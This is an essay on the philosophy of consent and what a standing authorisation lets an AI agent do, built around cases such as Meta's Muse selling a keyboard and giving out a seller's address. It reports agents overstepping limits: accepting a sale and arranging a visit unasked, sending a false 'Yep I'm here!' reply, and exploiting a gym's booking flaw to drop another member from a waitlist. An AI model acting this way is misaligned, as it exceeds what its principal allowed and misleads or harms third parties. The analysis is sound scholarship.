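# Standing authorisation and consent to actions by AI systems that no one can foresee

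## What consent and standing authorisation do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. The person who authorises it is its principal, a term from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A principal who had to approve every step would save little work, so AI agents often run on a standing authorisation, which is granted once and covers many later acts without a fresh request. The question of what such a grant permits is older than AI agents. Philosophers have asked it about consent in general, courts have asked it about employees and brokers, and medical ethicists have asked it about blood samples that laboratories keep for studies nobody has yet designed.

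### A keyboard for sale

A small sale in Toronto in September 2026 turned on this question. Meta had released Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a system that takes a goal, advances the work on its own, can fill in forms and negotiate, and carries on after the person has closed the app. Later that month Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. One of them was a Logitech keyboard at CA$15, according to the screenshots that NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes. Muse accepted CA$10 for it, told the buyer that a meeting elsewhere was impossible and gave him Robb's home address, as Lautier reported in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*. (Mint, an Indian news outlet, put the offer at $600, which is hard to square with a CA$15 listing and with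 Robb's complaint that the price was too low.)

The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and didn't know about the visit. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account, and only then told Robb what had happened, according to smartmania.cz's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026).

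Robb posted his own account the same night, writing that Muse had "told people my address and agreed a lowball price". David Singleton, an engineering executive at Meta, gave the company's first response. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, quotes him as writing that when Meta had looked into similar reports before, "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up.

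Robb then went through the activity records with Meta and changed part of his account. During set-up, Muse had offered him one-off or permanent permission for it to send Marketplace messages, and he had chosen "Allow Always". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that this permission covered a reply template containing the address, which Robb had supplied as the pickup location. He had still expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said the company also intends to make the prompt clearer.

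By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about what Robb had done when he chose "Allow Always", and hardly at all about the events. Both could be right, because Singleton's finding is about whether the software stayed within a setting, while Robb's complaint is about how much permission he had given by choosing it. The exact wording of the prompt matters a good deal, and a promise to make it clearer suggests that it left some room for Robb's reading.

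Meta's public descriptions are consistent with it too. At the launch Meta said that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Closing a sale through a Marketplace message is neither. In November Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) told new users that purchases need approval every time, that they can choose how long a permission lasts for other tasks, and that "Each yes covers only what you approved". Robb and Singleton could both accept that last statement, because it doesn't settle anything until someone has worked out what the person approved.

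### Permission as the waiver of a claim

The oldest part of the answer comes from moral philosophy. Suppose Ana owns a car. Before she says anything, Ben and everyone else have a duty to her to leave it alone, which means she has a claim against each of them. She also has a separate power to release a person from that duty by telling him so. If she tells Ben "take it on Saturday", he doesn't wrong her by driving it on Saturday, though he would have without her permission. This is permissive consent, which Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, sums up as consent that "releases people from duties".

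According to the philosophical essay *The Scope of Consent*, a person who consents keeps her rights and makes a limited exception for some people to do some things. When Ana lends Ben her car, his sister still may not drive it, and Ben still may not take Ana's bicycle. Within those limits, Ana can lend the car for a good reason, on a whim or to impress her boss. An official who grants planning permission, by contrast, has to check whether the proposed house meets the criteria. People need a power like Ana's because a right that nobody could waive would block help as well as harm. For example, a patient who could not waive her right against being touched could never have an operation. But the power also exposes people to risk, because they can waive a protection by mistake or for the wrong person.

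For this reason the essay ties the power to understanding. The person consenting has to understand that she has the power, what she is doing in using it, and something about the act and who will carry it out. She does not need to know every detail. Ana's consent covers Ben's route even if she does not know it, and he does not have to ring her at each junction to ask whether he may turn left. A person can also permit something without agreeing to it. In another of the essay's examples, a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the syringe turns out to come from Scotland. She permitted the use of that syringe, but she did not agree to a Scottish one, since nobody can agree to what they have no idea of.

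This counts against Robb up to a point. He never had a CA$10 sale in mind, but that alone does not show that he did not permit one. The argument works only if the difference between answering an inquiry and concluding a sale matters as little to consent as the difference between a Welsh syringe and a Scottish one. It fails if the difference is more like that between surgery on the ear and surgery on the foot, where consent to the first plainly does not cover the second. Theories of scope deal with which differences matter. The scope of a consent is the set of acts it makes permissible.

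An act of consent can also fail to permit what it is about. *The Scope of Consent* imagines two joint owners, either of whom can sell the property they share. One tells a friend that he may use it, unaware that the other has already sold it. What she says is clear, but it does not make his use permissible. The same is true of a form signed at gunpoint. Similarly, a log entry recording "Allow Always" is good evidence of which button a person pressed but weaker evidence of what that made permissible. Nobody coerced Robb and the account was his own, so neither failure arises in his case, but the log alone does not settle what he permitted.

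### Four acts in one "yes"

So far Ana has only lent her car. If she asks Ben to sell it for her, she empowers him to act in her name, which no loan does. When Ben accepts a buyer's offer, Ana owes the buyer the car. The law of agency exists to manage this. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain that in the United States a principal bears the consequences of what a human representative does within his authority, including his mistakes and the judgment calls that the principal would not have made. Permission frees another person from a duty, while empowerment lets that person place duties on you, so a borrower with permission to drive the car anywhere for a year still cannot sell it.

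Ana might go further and promise Ben that she will accept whatever price he gets. If she had only authorised him to sell the car and he sold it for a tenth of its value, she would owe the buyer the car but still be entitled to complain to Ben about the price. By promising to accept any price, she gives up that complaint in advance.

Accepting a risk is different from permitting the harm. If Ana lends Ben her car in January, she knows it may come back dented. If it slides on ice through nobody's fault, she can hardly hold the dent against him, though she has not permitted him to dent it. If he hits a wall because he was reading his messages, he has wronged her. She knew when she lent the car that drivers sometimes do that, but foreseeing that someone might misbehave does not waive the claim that he should not.

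Between people who know each other, the words and the setting usually show which of these has happened. A button marked "Allow Always" gives much less information. In Robb's case it was at least a permission, since he had a claim against others writing from his account and waived it for Marketplace replies. He probably also waived a claim over his address, because he had entered it as the pickup location, which is of little use if buyers never learn it. Even so, Robb raised a question of timing, because he considered permission to answer inquiries separate from approval for a particular buyer to come to his building.

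It is less clear whom Robb's waiver released. Somebody has to owe a duty before it can be waived, and Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and that in most current settings they are not agents in the legal sense either. If Muse owes no duties, Robb presumably released Meta, which runs the software.

The hard question in this case is whether the setting also empowered Muse to sell, because the same text can be both a message and an acceptance. "Ten dollars is fine" goes out through the channel Robb had opened, so a control on messages will let it through, but unlike "the shop opens at nine", it also commits him to a sale. Meta could argue that Robb had listed goods for sale, asked Muse to deal with buyers and let it reply without limit, and that dealing with buyers normally ends in a deal. Robb could argue that permission to use a channel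 covers how Muse may communicate and leaves open what it may commit him to. Robb's argument seems stronger as a matter of consent. The legal answer may be different, since courts also infer authority from circumstances and give weight to what the buyer had reason to believe.

A promise is by far the least likely reading. The choice was between two durations of a permission, and the reported exchange includes no request for Robb to commit to anything. In the replies quoted by the press, Singleton does not rely on such a promise either.

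Robb accepted some risk, since anyone who lets software answer strangers should expect a clumsy reply now and then. But "Yep I'm here!" was worse than clumsy, because it was false and kept the buyer standing outside for another eleven minutes. Robb couldn't waive all of that wrong, because he could waive only duties owed to him, and the buyer had his own claim against being misled. Robb later suggested that automatic replies should carry the label "Sent By Muse", which would at least have told the buyer what he was dealing with.

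### The principal names the end, the system picks the means

People have always given other people general, open-ended instructions, and they can now give them to software. A spreadsheet recalculates when someone changes a cell, and a search engine answers the query it gets. In both cases the user specifies the operation. With an AI agent, Cheong and colleagues write, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means". Their example is a traveller who asks for a flight home in time for a daughter's recital and wants the dentist moved if the two clash. Carrying out that one-sentence request involves searches, a payment, a message to the dentist's office and perhaps a second plan if the airline cancels. The goal, rather than a list of inputs, limits what the system may do.

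They describe three features of AI agents that make the eventual steps hard to foresee. An agent can start work by itself when something happens, such as an urgent email arriving. It can revise its plan as new information comes in, and it can keep a task going for days or weeks, retrying whatever failed. Robb's evening shows a mild version of this. A stranger's message set off a reply, and the exchange turned into a negotiation and then an appointment, all while the principal was somewhere else. Some of an agent's acts will be unforeseeable, meaning that the principal, when giving consent, could not reasonably have anticipated that kind of act or the circumstances in which it occurred. A low offer for a second-hand keyboard hardly qualifies, though a false assurance that the seller is at home comes closer.

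A human representative also chooses the means and often works unsupervised, but the law requires the representative to be loyal, take care, obey lawful instructions and report facts that matter. A representative who fails in these duties can lose money and reputation. The duties settle much of what a vague instruction leaves open. For example, a broker who is unsure whether the client would accept two-thirds of the asking price has good reason to call and ask. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot at present fulfil such duties, and one incident they cite bears directly on Robb's expectation. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before complying with an outsider's request about files, but complied anyway.

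Automatic supervision does not fill this gap on its own. Muse has a separate security agent that, according to Meta, checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. This check can catch overreach, where an AI agent goes beyond what the principal asked for, when the act also falls outside the settings. Mint reports that by May 2026 a database kept by the independent evaluator METR held 44 incidents in which AI agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. If the user grants wider permission than they intended, comparing each act with that permission will find nothing wrong. In Robb's case, the setting already allowed the replies.

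When a principal gives a standing authorisation, nobody, including the developer, can list the acts that will follow. The problem is what the authorisation makes permissible when one of those acts is of a kind the principal could not have foreseen, and for how long. If the authorisation does not cover an act, a further question is whether silence, a prediction of what the principal would have said, or approval after the event can take the place of consent.

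## What a general permission covers

When Ana lends Ben her camera, she doesn't know which pictures he will take, just as she didn't know his route when she lent him the car. Everyone who consents to anything is ignorant of some of the details, so ignorance alone doesn't make an AI agent's unforeseeable acts a special problem. If not knowing a detail were enough to put an act outside a permission, no permission would cover anything. Something else must set the limit, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

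### Open but bounded

In the essay *The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson separates the content of an act of consent from its normative scope. The content is what the consent is about, and it always follows the pattern "this person may do that kind of thing". The normative scope is what the consent actually makes permissible. A consent form signed at gunpoint makes nothing permissible.

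People consent to types of act. When Ben picks up the camera, he performs one particular act. Had he worn a different tie, it would have been a different particular act, but nobody thinks he would have needed to ask again. Manson concludes that all consent is broad, but within limits, which he calls "open-but-bounded". A customer who asks a shopkeeper for five red apples leaves open which ones, but four apples won't do, and neither will green ones. Manson applies the idea to people who give samples to biobanks for research that nobody has planned yet. Time can also be a limit, since consent to a kiss hardly covers a kiss twenty years later.

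Manson decides which details a patient must know by looking at her rights. Drawing blood punctures her skin, which nobody may do without her consent, but nobody needs her consent merely to use something made in Scotland. So she has to know about the puncture, but not that the syringe was made in Scotland. Manson rejects the test of whether she would have agreed anyway had she known, because people often consent to things they would have refused had they known how they would turn out, and their consent still stands.

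She can also make a detail matter by mentioning it. If she has a phobia of Scottish things and says so, a clinician who isn't sure where the syringe came from has to find out before using it. If she could easily have spoken up and didn't, whether using a Scottish syringe wrongs her depends on the theory of consent. Philosophers who think consent happens entirely in the mind have to say that it does, though the clinician may be blameless, while those who think of consent as a public act, like a promise, can say that it doesn't. Manson leaves this open in the essay, but he points out that people can leave a lot unsaid because they share so much background knowledge, and that someone who wants something unusual ought to mention it.

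Suppose Ana tells her AI agent "clear out my inbox" and goes to work. Most of the 4,000 messages in the inbox are newsletters and receipts, but one is an unread legal notice from her landlord's lawyer, giving her fourteen days to dispute a claim. The agent permanently deletes everything.

Ana didn't know the notice was there, but she didn't know about most of the newsletters either, so her ignorance alone doesn't put the notice's deletion outside her permission. Her background rights don't distinguish the two kinds of message, since she has a claim against other people deleting any of her mail. If her permission covers deleting the newsletters but not the notice, that has to be because of what she did when she gave the instruction.

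### What Ana had in mind

Tom Dougherty's book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts of what sets that line. On the simplest one, a person permits whatever she intends to permit. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* summarises the main argument for this account, which is about autonomy. The argument is that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, and controlling whether they consent would be worth little if they couldn't also control what they consent to. People have most control if they can settle this just by deciding, because having to communicate the decision is a further burden.

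This account usually comes with the view that consent itself is a state of mind. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend that view against Dougherty's earlier work. They accept that a promise must be communicated, but deny that consent must be. In one of their cases, Jane wants Jim to come to her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen think Jim has Jane's consent, although Ken never passed it on. Dougherty (2019) replies in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that Jane did express her decision publicly, when she spoke to Ken. The case is therefore a problem only for views that require the message to arrive.

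Alexander and colleagues also argue from blame, using sexual cases. If consent requires communication, a man who knows that his partner is willing but has not said so acts without consent. So does a man who knows that his partner is unwilling. The two men then seem equally culpable, which is very hard to accept. Dougherty replies that both act impermissibly but that the second does something far worse, and that the criminal law could punish him more severely or punish only him. This reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument.

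A better test of the intention account is a case where someone says yes without meaning it. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) describes a woman who has bought a vintage motorcycle that she believes doesn't work. To please her boss, she invites the boss to take it for a ride. The motorcycle starts, and the boss rides it. She never intended to permit a ride, so on the intention account the boss has wronged her. Manson finds it hard to see how, given that she freely offered. Woodard gives a milder example, in which a host says "please, bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, but the guest has a Labrador. Surely the guest can bring the Labrador. Woodard also notes that a defender of intentions can reply that there was no consent in cases like these, but that the other person was blameless for acting as if there were.

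Whether Ana permitted the agent to delete the notice then depends on what she intended. She did if she wanted an empty inbox whatever was in it, but not if she meant the agent to remove only junk. The agent receives the same four words in both cases, so it can only estimate her intention, and ask her when a wrong estimate would be harmful.

### What she got across

On the second account, an act falls within the scope of consent only if the person intends to permit it and the recipient correctly interprets her as permitting it. The argument for this account also appeals to control, but over other people's conduct. As Woodard puts it, a person doesn't really control what others do unless they do it because she consented.

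Dougherty objects that this makes consent arrive too late. If Ana leaves Ben a note saying he can borrow her car, she has not consented until he reads it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, raises a similar worry about an email granting permission that ends up in a spam filter. The sender has done everything she can to release the other person from a duty, but the duty remains because the email was filtered out. Danielle Bromwich, in her review of Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent*, thinks the delay is an advantage of the account. If the note falls behind a shelf, Ben has no good reason to think he may take the car, so he could not justify taking it. Bromwich's point seems stronger if consent is mainly there to let recipients justify themselves, and Renzo's seems stronger if it is mainly there to give people control over what others owe them. Renzo thinks consent serves both parties.

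The account also needs to specify how closely the two understandings have to match. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, work this out with the case of Vincent, a patient who agrees to let his doctor put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind used for blood tests, but the biopsy needs a much wider one, and he would have refused if he had seen it beforehand.

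Vincent and the doctor don't need to picture the same needle. If a friend texts "I'm outside waiting in my car", she has communicated successfully even if the reader expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. But sharing a word isn't enough, because a gramophone needle is also a needle and Vincent didn't agree to one of those. His consent depends on the category each of them had in mind, given the setting. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the wide one, even if it surprised him. If he took it to mean a blood-test needle while the doctor meant any medical needle, he consented only to a blood-test needle. And if he took it to mean a blood-test needle while the doctor meant specifically the wide one, their communication failed and he consented to nothing.

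The same method works on the inbox. If Ana meant "delete the junk" and the agent took her to mean "delete everything", the two meanings overlap on the junk, so her consent covers deleting the junk but not the notice. But if by "clear out" she meant moving everything into an archive, and the agent took her to mean permanent deletion, the two meanings don't overlap. The method then gives a severe result for an ordinary ambiguity, since it implies that the agent deleted even the newsletters without her consent.

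The agent can address this by telling Ana, before it starts, what it is about to do and to which messages. "I will permanently delete 3,100 newsletters and leave everything else" gives her a chance to notice a mismatch, whereas she could say yes to "Clean up inbox?" while meaning something quite different.

It is also unclear who has to understand Ana. Her consent, like Robb's, presumably releases the company that runs the software, but usually nobody there reads her instruction. The account therefore applies only if we treat the software's interpretation as the company's. That seems fair when the company chose to put the software in that position, but it stretches an idea that philosophers developed for two people talking.

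### What the evidence supports

Dougherty defends the third account, on which scope depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) quotes the principle in full. It has three conditions. The person must have given consent and not withdrawn it. The available evidence must sufficiently support the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to the act. The evidence the recipient would have after making the enquiries he ought to make must support that interpretation too.

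Evidence counts only if both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on the question. It can include conventions, the setting and what the recipient knows about the person, and how much is enough depends partly on what a misunderstanding would cost. (The law asks a related question about how a representative could reasonably have read an instruction.)

The argument for the account is that people use consent to justify themselves to each other. A guest who brings a Labrador can say "you told me to bring my dog", and the host has no good answer, even if she privately wanted only golden retrievers. For the same reason, the owner of the motorcycle can't complain about the ride.

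When someone asks a helper to clear out a garage, the helper normally throws away the rubbish but asks about a box of passports. Much the same convention applies to an inbox. Suppose Ana has also filed every earlier letter from her landlord. The notice has a deadline, and she can't undo its deletion. All this counts against interpreting her as permitting the agent to delete it, so on Dougherty's account the deletion falls outside the scope of her consent. The agent would have had to look for evidence of what she permitted, searching harder the higher the stakes, and ask her if the evidence didn't settle the question.

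An AI agent is in some ways well placed to find out what Ana has permitted. It can check in seconds how she has treated every previous letter from a lawyer, which a friend helping her for an afternoon could not. This also makes the standard more demanding, since a recipient of permission who can check so easily has less excuse for not checking. But searching years of her correspondence may itself be something she has not permitted.

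Ichikawa's main objection is that the account treats a duty to check as part of consent itself. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the doctor should make sure that the patient has understood. Ichikawa finds it strange that, on Dougherty's principle, the biopsy is outside the patient's consent before the doctor checks and may be inside it afterwards, even if the patient has done nothing in between. On Ichikawa's view, the patient either consented or didn't, and the doctor has a separate duty to find out. A doctor who skips the check treats the patient carelessly, but has not committed an assault if the patient did mean to agree.

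Woodard and Bromwich also both worry that the principle gives too little guidance. It doesn't specify what the two sides must reasonably accept, how much checking is enough or which decisions are high-stakes. When the two sides already disagree about what is reasonable, it does little to help them agree.

### Where the verdicts differ

In the simplest version of Ana's case, where she meant the junk and the agent deleted everything, all three accounts agree that she didn't permit the agent to delete the notice. They disagree when her intention, her words and the agent's interpretation differ. The last three columns of the table show whether her consent covers deleting the notice.

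| What Ana meant | What she wrote | How the agent interpreted it | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the junk | "Clear out my inbox" | Delete every message | No | No | No |
| Delete every message | "Clear out my inbox" | Delete every message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete every message | "Clear out my inbox" | Delete the junk, wrongly counting the notice as junk | Yes | No | No |
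| Delete the junk (she was exaggerating) | "Delete every message, unread ones too" | Delete every message | No | No | Yes |

The case where Ana exaggerates is a problem for the first two accounts. She gave an explicit instruction, the agent followed it, and she now complains because of a limit she never stated. Her complaint seems weak, assuming such plain wording is enough even for a legal notice. The evidence account gives the more believable answer here.

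It does worse where Ana did want every message gone and the agent guessed right. She could fairly object that the agent recklessly risked her legal position, but it is odd to tell her that she never permitted something she wanted, asked for and got. Ichikawa's separation of consent from the duty to check handles this better, because she can then say that the agent had her permission and should still have asked.

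One of Renzo's proposals fits the case where the agent deletes the notice by mistake and Ana happens not to mind. He thinks consent can be defective when the person has the right attitude but the recipient isn't responding to it. Defective consent still has some effect, but it leaves someone with a further duty, such as to apologise, compensate or explain. On this view, Ana lost nothing she meant to keep, but somebody owes her an explanation of why a system that was supposed to spare important mail deleted some.

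The disagreement matters most afterwards, when someone has to decide whether Ana was wronged and by whom. It matters less to a developer deciding how an agent should behave, because the agent can't tell in advance which of these cases it is in. On any of the three accounts, an agent told to "clear out my inbox" that finds an unread legal notice should leave it alone or ask.

### How much the person has to understand

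Millum and Bromwich argue that a person can give valid consent without understanding the risks. On their account, when Ana lets an agent work in her mailbox, she only has to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. If she also had to understand the risks, most of the permissions that people actually give to software would be invalid.

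The first two conditions concern the act of consenting. Someone who taps "Allow" believing that the button closes an advertisement hasn't consented to anything, and neither has someone who doesn't know that tapping it counts as agreement. The third condition, which draws on the idea of overlapping categories, is that the two sides must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. If a patient agrees to let a doctor draw his blood, thinking she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, he has not permitted her to use a needle, because he hasn't understood the part of the proposal that would violate his rights without his consent.

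For Ana, that part is the permanent loss of messages. She needs to know whether "clear out" means archive or destroy, but not how the agent sorts mail or in what order it works. By the same test, Robb's reaction suggests that he and Meta shared an understanding about replies to buyers but not about sales.

Millum and Bromwich defend leaving risks off the list. They imagine Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to an experimental injection. His doctor discloses two risks and warns him that there may be others. There are two more, which no scientist knows about. If Miguel had to understand every fact relevant to his interests, his consent would be invalid, and so would everyone's consent to anything with unknown risks. By the same reasoning, the principal of an AI agent can validly permit the agent to act even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

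The developer still can't keep quiet about known risks that it has reason to think would matter to the user. In another version of the case, the doctor knows about a third risk and withholds it, although she has reason to think that it would matter to Miguel. Millum and Bromwich agree that his consent is now invalid, but they attribute this to her conduct, because she takes illegitimate control of his decision by withholding the information. If a company knew that its agent sometimes destroyed unread mail and left this out of the set-up screen, a user's consent could be invalid for the same reason, even though an equally ignorant user's consent would be valid if the company had not known either.

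Medical ethicists usually ask for more than this. Millum and Bromwich accept that a consent process can have further aims, such as protecting patients' interests or helping them choose well, but their claim is only about what it takes to waive a right. A set-up screen could meet their conditions and still be a poor way to help someone decide.

The first condition may also be harder to meet than it looks, because most people authorise AI agents by telling them to do things. "Clear out my inbox" is an instruction, and Ana may not think she is waiving any claim when she types it. Dougherty holds that a directive can itself be consent. If someone asks a friend to walk her dog, the friend can lead the dog out of the house without separate permission. Bromwich points out in her review that, on this view, people can consent without understanding that they are doing so. Most theorists disagree, but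 it is hard to believe that Ana's agent needed a second message before it could delete a single newsletter. Perhaps it is enough that she knew she was letting it do something to her mail that others may not.

Whether consent was valid can matter even when nobody behaved badly. Millum and Bromwich discuss a neighbour who mishears a request for her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower, and says yes. The borrower does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to keep it, her mistake would give her grounds to ask for it back, which she would not have if her consent had been valid. Similarly, if an agent moves messages to a bin for thirty days, Ana can still get them back during that time. If it deletes them permanently, she cannot recover the notice even if she establishes that she never consented.

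## The argument against a single yes-or-no grant

A binary grant is a standing authorisation that simply turns an AI agent on or off, with no limits on the kind of act, the amount or the duration. It gives the agent much less guidance than an instruction such as "Clear out my inbox", which at least names a task. Robb's "Allow Always" came close to a binary grant because it set no limit on what messages could do, although it applied only to Marketplace messages. The main argument against binary grants is that an AI agent will do things its principal couldn't foresee, and a switch can't separate the permitted ones from the rest. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "couldn't foresee" means, because ordinary consent works well despite some surprises.

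### Three kinds of surprise

The mildest kind of unforeseen action is an unknown instance of a known type. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, imagine a travel assistant that books a non-refundable flight, or a hotel in a dangerous neighbourhood. They ask whether a traveller who can't follow the system's reasoning has genuinely consented to its choices. But few people could follow a human travel agent's reasoning either. The traveller wanted a flight and a hotel without knowing which ones. Consent normally works this way if Manson is right that all consent is broad within limits. The non-refundable fare is closer to the limit because it takes away her option to cancel, which many travellers would want to decide for themselves.

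An AI agent can also take a type of action that its principal never considered. Jack Luo, a computer science student in California, set up an assistant with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and other platforms. The assistant created a dating profile for him and began screening potential dates, according to The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting*. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". A dating site is a platform, so the wording of his instruction covered what the agent did. But he probably didn't consent to it, since people wouldn't take an instruction to join some platforms as a request to look for dates.

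A case from Australia is clearer. In August 2026 The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* described a man whose agent found a flaw in his gym's booking software and used it to book him into classes further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him to the top of a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved him from fourth to third, and explained that it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a reservation. Someone who asks a receptionist about a waiting list has not permitted her to strike off another member. Ordinary consent deals with an act like this by leaving it out. (The man couldn't have waived the other member's claim to the place anyway.)

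The hardest surprises involve a familiar type of act in circumstances that change its meaning. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa 2021) describes a visitor who gets permission at the front door to come in, but instead returns in the middle of the night and enters without knocking. The owner consented to the visitor entering her house, but the visitor still violates her rights. Robb's automatic "Yep I'm here!" is a similar case involving an AI agent. The reply would have been fine if he had been at home.

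Suppose Ana lets her agent chase unpaid invoices with a polite standard letter, and one letter reaches a client on the morning of his wife's funeral. He had mentioned the funeral in an email the day before. A friend helping Ana with her accounts would have held the letter back without asking. But a control that limits the agent to certain types of act would let the letter through, because Ana allowed the agent to send reminders. Ordinary consent handles such cases only when both sides share a sense of which circumstances matter.

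### The argument and its premises

With these cases in view, the argument runs as follows:

1. Consent permits only acts that lie within its scope.
2. An open-ended AI agent will do some things that its principal could not have described in advance.
3. A binary grant has no means of marking which of those things are in scope.
4. So a binary grant either permits too little to be useful, or people read it as permitting things the principal never agreed to.

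Robb's case illustrates both halves of the conclusion. If "Allow Always" is read narrowly, Muse could hardly have sold anything for him, but if it is read broadly, he had approved the visit as well as the sale.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of scope. It doesn't require people to settle every detail of an action before they consent to it. An article on automating consent, quoted in Cameron's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2018), says that consent concerns "a clearly defined action". If that meant an action with every detail settled, Ana couldn't lend Ben a camera. The premise also doesn't imply that every act outside the scope is wrong, because some acts, such as an agent looking up a train timetable, need nobody's consent.

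Premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means that Ana can't describe each individual act, it is true but doesn't count against binary grants, because the same is true of anything she asks Ben to do. To count against them, it has to mean that some acts will be of a type, or happen in circumstances, that she didn't have in view. This isn't true of every agent. One that can only propose meeting times is unlikely to surprise anybody with a new type of act, although it may still act in unforeseen circumstances, for example by proposing a time during a funeral.

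The premise is plausible for agents with wide access. Thirty experts met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the risks of AI agents. Their report, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), notes that a single instruction can set off long chains of actions that depend on one another. The dating profile and the gym list both resulted from short, ordinary requests.

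Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Computer scientists draw a similar contrast when they design access controls. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, where an agent acts for someone without constraints, from scoped delegation, where it may use only some of that person's powers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that unscoped delegation gives the agent "ambient authority" that it can reuse across tasks. Suppose Ana switches on access to her mailbox so that her agent can find a train ticket. The software then also lets the agent use the mailbox for anything else, including resetting the passwords to her other accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends authorising specific tasks so that permission for one job doesn't become a general licence.

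A yes-or-no grant usually comes with a shared understanding of what it covers. When one friend tells another to "go ahead", the permission has limits because both know what they were talking about. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer imagines telling a student that she may take "some" of his books. In formal logic "some" is compatible with "all", but she may not take them all. Lillehammer thinks that reasonable norms of consent include shared expectations about how to interpret such cases, which can also take account of time limits and unforeseen events.

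So the premise is true only when the switch is considered apart from the rest of the exchange. The argument therefore works only if the other sources of limits are too weak to limit the grant, as they often are with AI agents. Teachers and students have borrowed one another's books for centuries, but people haven't yet had time to form settled expectations about what a personal AI agent may do with a Marketplace account. An automatic check like the one in Muse also can't account for an expectation that exists only in the user's head.

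The conclusion is therefore too strong, because there is a sensible reading between the very narrow and the very wide one, on which the grant covers whatever both sides would reasonably expect. A developer could train an agent to follow that reading, and the agent would often get it right. But the argument does show a defect that even a valid binary grant can have. The agent decides afresh for each act whether the grant covers it, and the principal finds out afterwards what it decided.

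### Consenting to a gamble

One objection is that people often validly consent to gambles. Tilton and Ichikawa discuss the philosopher Hallie Liberto's example of a woman who has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and becomes pregnant. She would not have agreed if she had known she would become pregnant. She still consented to the sex because, in Liberto's words, she "consents to the gamble", though not to the pregnancy. Similarly, a principal might accept that an agent will sometimes do something odd, judge that the saved time is worth it, and have no complaint when the gamble turns out badly.

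This seems right about outcomes. If the agent books the flight Ana asked for and the airline cancels it, she knowingly accepted that risk. But removing someone from a waiting list was a further act, not an unlucky result of a permitted one. And as with Ben's driving, accepting a risk doesn't excuse carelessness. According to Physician's Weekly, the same is true in American malpractice law when patients consent to treatment. A notice that an AI agent "may make mistakes" should have similar limits.

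People do sometimes gamble on the acts themselves. A diner asks the chef to choose, or a customer lets a tattooist draw whatever she likes. This is consent to an unknown type of act, or something close to it, and it is surely valid. But both sides understand the arrangement, and it has limits. The diner has agreed to eat what the chef chooses and to nothing else. If Ana told her agent to do whatever it thought best with her photographs, knowing that she might hate the result, she would have no grounds to complain about an ugly album. Luo said that he "wanted to explore its capabilities" when he set up his agent, which partly resembles the diner's attitude. Someone who taps "Allow" to get past a set-up screen usually hasn't agreed to a gamble like this.

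There may also be risks that nobody has the power to permit. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, argue that a volunteer's consent can't make it permissible to run a study with a 50% risk of death for the benefit of others. One explanation they give is that people make mistakes and would very rarely gain from being able to permit such a study, so they are better off without that power.

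Segal and Wendler's principle might rule out a grant that put someone's life or liberty at an AI agent's disposal. But they also stress that people need the freedom to make bad choices, such as paying too much for something, and losing an inbox is much more like overpaying than like a 50% risk of death. People presumably could permit an agent's acts involving their mail, shopping and calendars, so the argument against a single yes-or-no grant in these areas has to depend on whether they actually did.

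### Consenting in ignorance

Another objection is that principals' deep ignorance does not invalidate their consent. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), by the philosopher Etye Steinberg, discusses AI products that change how they work over time, so that nobody can know what they are agreeing to when they consent. Steinberg calls this the problem of radical ignorance and accepts that informed consent to such products is impossible. Yet people also face radical ignorance in other settings where they seem able to consent. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being fully informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy.

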